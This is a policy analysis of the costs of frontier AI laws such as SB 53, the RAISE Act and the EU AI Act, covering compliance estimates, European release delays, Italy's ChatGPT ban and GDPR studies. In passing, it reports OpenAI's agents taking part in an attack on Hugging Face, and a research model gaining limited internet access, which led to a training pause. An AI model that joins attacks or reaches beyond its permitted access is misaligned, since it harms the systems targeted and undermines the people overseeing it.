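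The percentages are low partly because the analysts counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models and for serving customers. They defended this choice by arguing that the real obstacle is raising the capital. If a model trained with 10^26 operations instead used $100 million of computing, the spending threshold in the vetoed SB 1047, compliance would cost about 1.5% of that sum, roughly twenty times the published share but still small.

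The compliance costs themselves are less certain. The analysts called their estimate preliminary and left out several duties in Article 28b, such as those on training data and copyright, as well as any loss from releasing a model late. Their figure is per model, so a developer that released ten of the largest models in a year would pay €14 million, unless regulators let it reuse evidence from similar models. Outside scrutiny may also cost more than they assumed. In 2026 METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents had taken part. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models. The analysts allowed about that much for the entire external evaluation of a 10^26 model. The comparison is rough, since METR was investigating an incident and OpenAI supplied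 the access free, which probably cost it less than list price.

Some estimates for the EU's AI Act are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 paper and says the €400,000 applies to some types of AI system. The 2021 paper came two years before the Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, so its estimate cannot include the cost of meeting them. A cost of €400,000 could make a small company abandon a hiring tool, but it is less than 0.1% of the investment that The Future Society attributes to GPT-4.

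In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours that a rule would take. For a California privacy rule that requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, compared with an official estimate of 120. Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate the burden, though he called all the estimates "heroic" and offered them as a "gut check".

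Rinehart's estimates are weak evidence. A language model asked to imagine a compliance officer has no timesheets to consult, and Rinehart did not test the method on a rule whose real cost was known. The official number is also a guess, which economists made after talking to people in the industry, so the gap between the two does not show which one is wrong. In 2018, federal auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The privacy rule also has little to do with frontier AI. Rinehart reached totals in the billions of dollars by multiplying across all the businesses it could apply to, as many as 52,326.

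The same exercise included a Biden-era Commerce Department proposal that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 and got 333 hours per company, compared with estimates of 1,140 from Claude, 380 from Grok and 280 from ChatGPT. If only five companies had qualified, the official total would have come to 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. Trade groups, including CCIA, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low.

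Three months later, Rinehart applied the method to a frontier AI bill, New York's RAISE Act, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years, under a version of the bill that still included audits and a ban on risky releases. A Claude answer posted online, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, is probably one of those he used, since its upper figure for later years is also 1,600 hours. It allows 400 to 600 hours for writing the safety protocol, 300 to 400 for dealing with auditors and 100 to 150 for incident reporting. Its totals are too high. The eight first-year items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, but it reports 2,100 to 2,800, and the items for later years add up to 800 to 1,115, but it reports 1,200 to 1,600. It also leaves out the time needed to run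 any safety tests.

Rinehart opposed the bill, but his method yielded a compliance burden of about one full-time employee. He objected more to the bill's design than to its cost. AEI's later *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) assesses the laws that passed more favorably, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's fiscal analyses cover the state's spending, not what developers pay to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants to review incidents and enforce SB 53. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the final law sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

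No frontier developer appears to have published what SB 53 has cost it during the law's first eleven months. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, named the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act as regulatory risks in its May 2026 filing, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Anthropic's October filing had 93 pages of risk factors, including regulation (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Because such lists protect companies against later shareholder lawsuits, a law's inclusion is weak evidence of what it costs.

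The table compares the usable figures. An hour of work is valued at $250, the rate for an employee who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours.

| Source of the figure | Work it covers | Cost to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Evaluation, documents and quality management under the European Parliament's draft | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| Commerce Department, as divided by Rinehart | Quarterly reports on advanced models | 333 hours, about $83,000 a year |
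| Language models asked by Rinehart | Duties in New York's 2025 bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours, about $270,000 to $700,000 in the first year |
| Stan | Use of AI models in one outside investigation | About $400,000 |

The figures run from about $83,000 to €1.4 million, with the EU's heavier duties at the upper end. None of them measures what a developer has spent to comply with a frontier AI law.

### Fixed costs and smaller companies

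Suppose a developer needs 20 compliance staff at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The staffing number is illustrative and deliberately high, since 20 people work about 40,000 hours a year, fourteen times the highest figure for the RAISE bill.

The larger company pays a much smaller share because most compliance work does not grow with sales. A framework takes about as long to write for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. In The Future Society's figures, investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost less than doubles.

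Two percent of revenue can be a serious expense. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with that margin and $500 million in revenue would spend nearly a fifth of its operating profit on the $10 million cost of the 20 staff. For Anthropic, $10 million was about 80 minutes of revenue that quarter.

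State legislators responded to this problem with a $500 million revenue threshold. The main duties for companies below it are a short transparency report and incident reports, which should not need 20 staff. An earlier text of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, where 20 staff would have cost 10% of revenue. Raising it to $500 million cut the worst case to 2%. Costs still jump for a company that crosses the threshold, and a company near it might delay some sales to stay under. A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

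Critics say that rules like these entrench large incumbents, and they can point to the incumbents' support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 that asked Congress to write the rules of all three states into federal law and preempt the states. This support is probably not an attempt to burden rivals, because the companies that share the heavier duties, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, can easily afford 20 more staff. The incumbents may instead want protection from stricter state laws in the future.

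For a new company that wants to train a frontier model, computing is a far higher barrier than compliance. By The Future Society's figures, a 10^26 FLOP model takes an investment of about €2 billion, so spending $10 million on compliance staff would add about half a percent.

The charge that regulation entrenches large companies has more force against laws designed differently from California's SB 53. The EU's stricter tier has no revenue test, so a company with €50 million in revenue that trained one 10^25 FLOP model a year would spend about €1 million on compliance, or 2%, if The Future Society's figures hold. Michigan's pending bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, as the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. A young company often spends its investors' money for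 years before it has much revenue, so a spending test would catch some companies that California's revenue test spares. The Reason Foundation credits SB 53's narrow scope with keeping its costs down and fears that more states will adopt their own definitions.

The state laws could also reach more companies over time. Analysts cited by Mondaq project that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) says the law contains hints that its requirements could be extended to smaller developers as technology changes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) notes that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Startups usually lack the lawyers and lobbyists that large developers have to argue their side in such decisions.

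Audits may be the most serious remaining concern. If only a handful of qualified auditors exist in 2028, they can charge high prices, and a company just over the threshold will pay roughly what OpenAI pays. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028. More certified organizations could lower prices, though each would also bear the cost of certification.

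The state laws put no duties on companies that build products on frontier models, but these companies still bear some of the costs. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will change supplier contracts, purchasing checks and plans for handling incidents. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises business customers to review their contracts with developers and strengthen their own testing. A bank's legal department can absorb that work, but a ten-person startup may have to hire a lawyer. Such reviews are good practice for any company that relies on a powerful model, so only part of this cost comes from the laws.

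Higher prices are a smaller worry. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue passed its full $10 million compliance cost on to customers, a customer that buys $1 million of AI services a year would pay $200 more, compared with $20,000 more at the developer with $500 million in revenue. The smaller developer could hardly charge that much extra, because the customer could switch to the larger rival, so it would have to bear most of the cost itself.

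## Delayed and withheld models in Europe

Delay cost, the value lost when a rule makes a product reach users late, can far exceed the cost of paperwork. If a new model added $50 billion a year in value over its predecessor, each day of delay would cost about $137 million, and a 30-day delay about $4.1 billion. The daily cost is more than eighty times the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for evaluating and documenting a very large model.

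Users bear most of the loss from delayed models. Because they are never billed for it, a legislator who looks only at staff and audit fees can overlook this larger loss.

The loss from a delayed release depends on what people can use in the meantime. Customers lose little if they can switch to a rival model that is nearly as good. A delay in one region also loses only that region's share of the value. If a model is worth $50 billion a year and a fifth of that arises in the EU, a 30-day delay there costs about $0.8 billion. Paperwork delays a release only when it takes longer than everything else the company has to do before launch. Lawyers can write a transparency report while engineers finish their tests, in which case the report adds expense but no delay. A rule that requires official approval is more likely to delay a release, because the review may start only when the model is finished.

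### A count of 375 releases

The best evidence on how often companies hold models back is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States for 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

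The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), which together roughly make up the 68 cases in the study. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. If regulation accounted for the same share of cases in both markets, it held back about 9% of releases in the EU and 6% in the UK.

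Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data, and text collected from the web contains a lot of it. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, probably because a face or voice identifies a person directly.

Meta held back the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Without Meta, the overall rates would be lower.

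Europeans rarely had to do without the best model. GovAI tracked which model ranked highest over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The top-ranked model was never delayed in the UK and was delayed only once in the EU, where the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European programmers could still build that model into their own software from the first day. The delay therefore affected people who used the chat website, and they could still use rival chatbots.

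The gap between the EU and the UK is informative because the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. On this account, regulatory uncertainty can hold back a product even where the laws are similar. That is a reason to prefer short, specific duties like those in California's SB 53 over broad principles that regulators interpret years later. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the EU also has more languages to support and more national regulators to satisfy.

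Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. The researchers suggest that the companies had built larger compliance teams and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the rules. They add that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans, since US export controls had just led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

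### How far the count can be trusted

The study is weakest in explaining what caused the delays. Outsiders cannot see why a company postponed a launch, and a company that lobbies against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that had several causes. Two lawyers at DLA Piper write in FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026) that the largest provider of open models, evidently Meta, held back releases in 2024 and 2025 "for fear of regulatory risk". A company can sincerely fear a law and still overestimate what it requires. The study could also understate the law's role, because a company negotiating with a regulator may prefer not to mention legal trouble in public.

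The percentage of releases delayed or withheld also does not measure lost value, because a small variant of an old model counts as much as a flagship, and a week's wait as much as a permanent absence. Comparing Europe with the United States misses delays that a rule causes everywhere at once, as well as models that companies never built.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, which is their most relevant finding for the dispute over frontier rules. Figueiredo (2026) put this finding in a headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, but the Act had little chance to cause delays in the period studied. Its duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the eight years, and the European Commission could not yet enforce them. The evidence therefore does not settle whether the Act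 delays releases.

The study shows that a European regulation can keep models from users, which defenders of oversight sometimes doubt. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, draws a moderate conclusion from it and asks policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). At the time, the European Parliament was considering changes that would make data rules easier for AI developers to follow.

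### Since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can inspect a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the company, wherever the company is based. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. A separate law postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 or later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

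So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many recent safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. In a November letter, several organizations, including The Future Society, urged European leaders to go further and use the Commission's other powers, up to removing models from the market. The letter implies that the Commission was not already using those powers.

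Failing to publish the training-data summary that the Act requires has apparently not kept models off the market either. When enforcement began, 20 summaries were still missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The 39 published summaries had obvious gaps. Most developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and none listed the websites it had scraped itself.

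Europeans did wait for some AI products in the autumn of 2026, but the duties on model developers do not seem to explain the waits:

- **Apple's new Siri.** In September, Apple launched an AI version of its assistant in the UK but withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Neither side has fully explained why. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* blames a conflict between EU rules and Apple's closed systems. That points to the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors, more than to the AI Act.
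- **OpenAI's Dots.** This personal agent, which can book tables and order groceries for its user, appeared in September. It reached the EU, the UK and Switzerland on December 2, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The UK and Switzerland are outside the AI Act and waited just as long as the EU. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got Dots at the same time as Americans on that plan.
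- **OpenAI's Astra.** In September, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because demand for the Astra model had strained its systems. Europeans met a second limit, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, reports: Astra had no EU data zone, the option that lets customers keep their data in the EU.

Four months is a short period, and as far as the public record shows, the Commission has not yet fined a company or ordered a model off the market. The first fine or order may change how companies plan European launches. Nobody seems to have repeated GovAI's count for the months since August.

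### The survey behind the 60% figure

Opponents of European regulation often cite a more alarming number, that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK have had to delay launches. Those who cite it tend not to name the source. The DLA Piper lawyers, for instance, mention only a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms.

The App Association (ACT), a trade group for small technology companies, commissioned two surveys, one in Europe and one in the United States, and the 1,000 firms are the total of both. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) gives the European results. TechnoMetrica, an American polling firm, questioned 557 owners and senior managers online between August 26 and September 7, 2025, drawing them from commercial panels of respondents, which are not random samples. Their companies were all in technology, with no more than 250 employees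 and less than $35 million in revenue.

About half of the companies, some 280, were building AI products. Of these, 14% said that regulation had "significantly" delayed product development and 45% said "somewhat". In the American survey, 44% of developers also reported delays from regulation, although the United States had no general AI law. The gap of about 15 percentage points is a better estimate of what Europe's rules add than the headline 60%, though it also reflects privacy, competition and every other kind of law. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* credited the difference to AI rules, but most of the AI Act did not yet apply when the managers answered.

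These companies had a median revenue of $2.15 million, and most relied on models from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. None resembles a frontier developer, so the survey is more useful as evidence about frontier developers' customers. Sixty percent of the companies said they got access to AI tools later than companies elsewhere, though only 14% called the delay significant. This is consistent with the 11% in the GovAI study, because one withheld model can affect hundreds of firms.

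Of the same managers, 61% expected rules to speed up the uptake of AI by creating clarity and trust, and 16% expected them to slow it down. A majority also thought that more rules would strengthen innovation. The App Association left these answers out of its executive summary.

That summary also estimates that delays cost the average small technology company $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Most of this is lost savings, which the summary miscalculates by starting from a typical firm's total operating expenses, $1.75 million, instead of the amount it saves with AI. It multiplies those expenses by four factors: the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the part of the savings that depends on the delayed models (50%) and the part that firms cannot recover by other means (70%).

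$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000 for a delay of one year

The formula omits the size of the savings, so it assumes that AI saves a firm all its operating expenses. The median saving in TechnoMetrica's results was 8.9%, and using that figure reduces the loss to about $28,000 for a year's delay and $7,000 for three months. The total then falls to between $38,000 and $90,000. Most of that is lost revenue, which is calculated by assuming that affected firms lose 5% to 10% of their sales.

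### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provided a test of what happens when a regulator takes a tool away, beyond what managers say in surveys. On March 20, OpenAI discovered a security flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's data. Italy's data protection authority then ruled that the service violated European privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users on March 31. It restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

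Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban to estimate what ChatGPT was worth to companies. The ban was a surprise and had nothing to do with the economy, so share prices could not have reflected it beforehand. Other events also moved Italian shares that month. To separate their effects from the ban's, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

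They paired 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies from the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in the UK, similar in market value and profitability. Within each group, they separated companies that stood to gain a lot from ChatGPT, such as those in information and professional services, from companies that stood to gain less. The effect of the ban is then:

(exposed Italian firms − other Italian firms) − (exposed European firms − other European firms)

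Comparing exposed companies with others in Italy removes whatever hit all Italian shares. Comparing that gap with the one outside Italy removes whatever hit technology-related shares across Europe. The main estimate is a loss of 8.7%. Outside Italy, exposed companies beat the others by 4.7% during the ban, which implies that exposed companies in Italy trailed the others by about 4%. Other ways of measuring exposure gave losses between 6.8% and 9.2%. On the same kind of comparison, younger Italian companies fell about 6.8% behind older ones, and smaller companies 7.1% behind larger ones. Bertomeu and colleagues conclude that a cheap tool had been helping newcomers catch up with established firms, and that the ban protected the established firms.

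The researchers got similar estimates when they compared Italy only with the UK, leaving out France, Spain and Germany, which had announced investigations of their own. They also looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no comparable drop among the exposed firms, so the fall does not look like these companies' usual reaction to bad news about Italy.

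Still, four weeks without ChatGPT would not explain such a large loss. A share price reflects many years of future profits. For a company worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing an entire month's profit would cut the value by about 0.6%. Investors must have feared a much longer restriction, or something other than the ban moved the prices. Exposed firms also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained unsure about future regulation. That is possible, but the lack of recovery would also make sense if something other than the ban caused the loss. The study's estimate gives more weight to companies with a higher market value, so a few large firms in two industries could have strongly influenced it.

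The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, possibly because investors expected some companies to gain what others lost. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of damage to the Italian economy. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, concentrates on financial analysts instead. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer and less accurate forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

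Programmers seem to have adapted quickly. Bertomeu and colleagues cite an early study by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky in which coding output recovered after a few days, while searches for tools to get around the block rose. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) has since replaced that version, so the early estimates deserve less weight.

Italy's ChatGPT ban is weak evidence about the effects of disclosure rules. The ban took away overnight a product that companies were already using, with no date for its return, while SB 53 cannot keep any product off the market. Companies also could not plan for the ban, whereas a developer can build a known disclosure duty into its schedule from the start.

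The study is more relevant to rules that can remove a model from the market, including the Commission's new powers. If investors reacted so strongly to losing ChatGPT in early 2023, when few companies depended on it, a sudden order against a leading model would probably do more damage today. Advance notice and a clear way to regain access would reduce that damage. This is a reason to design such powers carefully, but it does not show that regulators should never have them.

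### When developers delay themselves

Developers also cause delays themselves. In 2026 two leading developers slowed their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

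At the rate in the $50 billion example, a six-week delay costs about $5.8 billion and OpenAI's 11-day delay about $1.5 billion, if each day of pause postpones a release by a day. The release may be postponed by much less, because staff can use the time for other research and a company can shorten later stages. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A short pause may therefore cost less than these figures suggest, and also improve safety less.

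Both companies accepted delays in a market where a few months' lead is valuable. They evidently thought some delay was worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every delay destroys value.

Deregulators can instead conclude that companies already slow down when they see a reason to, without a law requiring it. A developer knows more about its own models than a regulator does, can pause at the right moment, and can resume as soon as the problem is fixed. A legislator who writes a fixed waiting period into law has none of these advantages and would delay harmless models as well as risky ones.

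But a developer also decides alone when to end a pause, and its rivals can keep training in the meantime. Alex Bores describes this pressure when he warns that companies will cut safety testing to keep customers. A six-week pause like Anthropic's is easier for a company near the front of the field than for one trying to catch up. Voluntary pauses are therefore most likely among developers that can spare the time, which may not be the ones posing the greatest risk.

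## Innovation, investment and share prices after regulation

A delayed model usually arrives eventually, and users can often use a rival in the meantime. The case against regulation depends mainly on more lasting losses, such as startups that never find funding and inventions that nobody pursues. Economists cannot observe these losses directly, so they compare what happened after a rule took effect with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Much of the evidence concerns the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, long enough for its effects to appear in the data.

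### Startup funding after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European companies closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The fall was much smaller between April 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and May 2018. New companies, companies that depend on data and companies that sell to consumers lost the most.

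The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The Colorado job forecasts used declines of at least 17% in weekly deals and 39.6% in the amount per deal, while DCI, a research group that promoted the study, reported declines of 26.1% in monthly deals and 33.8% in the amount per deal. If both of DCI's figures held for the same companies, European startups would have raised only about half as much as they otherwise would have. A privacy law alone is unlikely to have caused a shortfall that large, so something else, such as faster growth in American funding, probably explains part of it.

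The comparison can also exaggerate the loss to the world. Suppose an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin startup to one in Boston because of the GDPR. The gap between Europe and the United States widens by $20 million, although total funding has not changed. Europe has lost $10 million, which gives any single state or country a reason to fear regulating alone, but the shift isn't evidence of less invention overall.

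*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), by two of the same researchers, used a stricter design called a triple difference. It compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European startups equally. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the others. Established American investors also led deals or invested alone less often, which suggests that they became less willing to judge European companies without a local partner.

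SB 53 and similar state laws should do much less of this damage, because their heavier duties would apply to a young AI company only once it had succeeded, whereas the GDPR applied to a ten-person startup as soon as it handled customers' data. The finding about American investors applies more widely, since outsiders may avoid any market whose rules they find hard to understand. A patchwork of fifty state laws could deter foreign investors from American startups, even if each law were mild.

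### The apps that disappeared

One estimate of lost innovation comes from phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

Their explanation is that a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it, and the GDPR raised that cost and lowered that revenue. Developers had to pay for legal advice and data protection officers, and the law restricted targeted advertising. For example, a developer might expect an app to earn €10,000 and cost €8,000 to build. If the law adds €1,500 to the cost and takes €1,000 from the revenue, the developer would lose €500 and so would drop the idea.

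Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages weak prospects also prevents some hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%. Their estimate doesn't include the value of the privacy that users gained.

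In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blamed Google for most of the disappearances. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must support newer versions of Android, and it then removed those that developers had not updated, its first removal on that scale in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, and it had already been shrinking at a similar pace. The researchers add that Europe produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. That point is weaker, because store sales figures probably leave out advertising, which brings in about two thirds of all app revenue.

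The purge better explains the apps that left than the new ones that never came, though the Oxford researchers think stricter screening by Google discouraged those too. Developers' own accounts suggest a real but smaller effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019 and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. Because the GDPR applies to anyone with users in the EU, the researchers also had few unaffected apps to compare with the rest.

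The app market had around 200,000 new products a quarter in 2016 and 2017, most of them cheap to make. A fixed cost of a few thousand euros can eliminate many such products, but it won't change the decision to release a model that cost a billion. A frontier rule would cause a similar loss only if it applied to the many small companies that build on frontier models, which the state laws do not cover.

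### Staying below the limit

A law that exempts small companies creates a different problem, because some companies will stay small to keep the exemption. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, using records of French companies. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many labor duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff.

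Larger companies are generally more likely to file patents, but the researchers found a dip among companies just below 50 employees. When companies' export markets suddenly grew, most invented more, since an invention is more profitable in a bigger market. Companies just under the limit responded much less, apparently because growth would have taken them over it. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers concluded that the duties work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce French innovation by about 5%. Almost all of the loss was in small improvements, and companies that accepted the cost of growing still pursued radical inventions.

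This is stronger evidence than the GDPR studies for the general claim that rules can reduce invention, because companies on either side of the limit are otherwise alike. Companies past the limit also invent less, because the cost of the labor duties grows with their workforce and so reduces the profit they keep from each invention.

The state frontier laws have a similar limit at $500 million of revenue. At the 11% operating margin that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, a company earns $10 million of profit on about $91 million of sales. If crossing the limit brought the deliberately high $10 million compliance bill from the earlier example, the company would earn more by staying just under $500 million than by growing to anything less than about $591 million. With a bill of $1 million, closer to the published estimates, that range shrinks to about $9 million. A company that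 doubles its sales every year would pass through even the wider range in three months, so it has little reason to limit its growth.

The compute threshold may tempt developers more. A company that trains a model with 9×10^25 operations instead of 10^26 avoids the state laws completely and probably loses little quality. That incentive weakens as the best models move far above the threshold, because staying below it would then mean accepting a clearly inferior product. The French result has little bearing on Google or OpenAI, which are far above both limits. Their compliance costs barely change with the next invention or the next billion dollars of sales, so those costs take almost nothing from the reward for inventing.

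### Draghi's diagnosis and the patent record

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave opponents of regulation their most prominent European support in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He reported that the EU had about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and that close to 30% of European "unicorns" (startups that reach a value of $1 billion) founded between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. He argued that complying with so many rules diverts money from research to paperwork and burdens small companies most. He also criticized the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold that some leading models had already passed.

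Draghi gave as much attention to Europe's divided markets, shortage of risk capital and low research spending as he did to regulation, and he called for additional investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year. The companies that moved between 2008 and 2021 did so before the AI Act became law. Draghi's complaint about regulation is mainly that there are many overlapping laws, which supports preemption or simplification more than having no frontier rule. A single law for a few very large developers adds little to the burden on a young European company.

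In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper for the London School of Economics (LSE), Tomić and Dragičević (2026) tested this diagnosis using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They chose three sets of rules that critics often accuse of stifling innovation: the GDPR, the European Green Deal climate program, and the AI Act. For each, they compared the average number of patents in the affected technology before and after the rules. The table gives the growth they found.

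| Rules and technology | Years compared | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | 2015–17 with 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Green Deal, climate technology | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| Green Deal, batteries | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | 55.2% | 40.1% | 124.9% |
| AI Act, core AI | 2016–20 with 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |

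European patenting did not decline in absolute terms after any of the three rules. That refutes only the crudest version of the deregulation argument, because patenting in a technology can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have without a rule. Tomić and Dragičević also write that the EU did not lag the United States or other comparators, but by their own figures, EU patenting grew more slowly than the rest of the world's in all four comparisons, and more slowly than that of the United States in privacy technology.

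Their test of the AI Act is the weakest. The only year they count as "after" is 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, but none of its duties applied before February 2025 (Chambers, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). A surge of patents in 2021 can therefore show whether the prospect of a law discouraged inventors, but not what compliance costs them.

Subsidies also make the results harder to interpret. The EU accompanied the AI Act with a €43 billion program for computer chips and about €15 billion for digital technology research, and it supported the Green Deal with a €1 trillion investment plan. Spending and rules rose together so closely that the researchers could not separate their effects, and they interpret the results as the effect of both combined. A country that adopted the rules without the subsidies might see quite different results.

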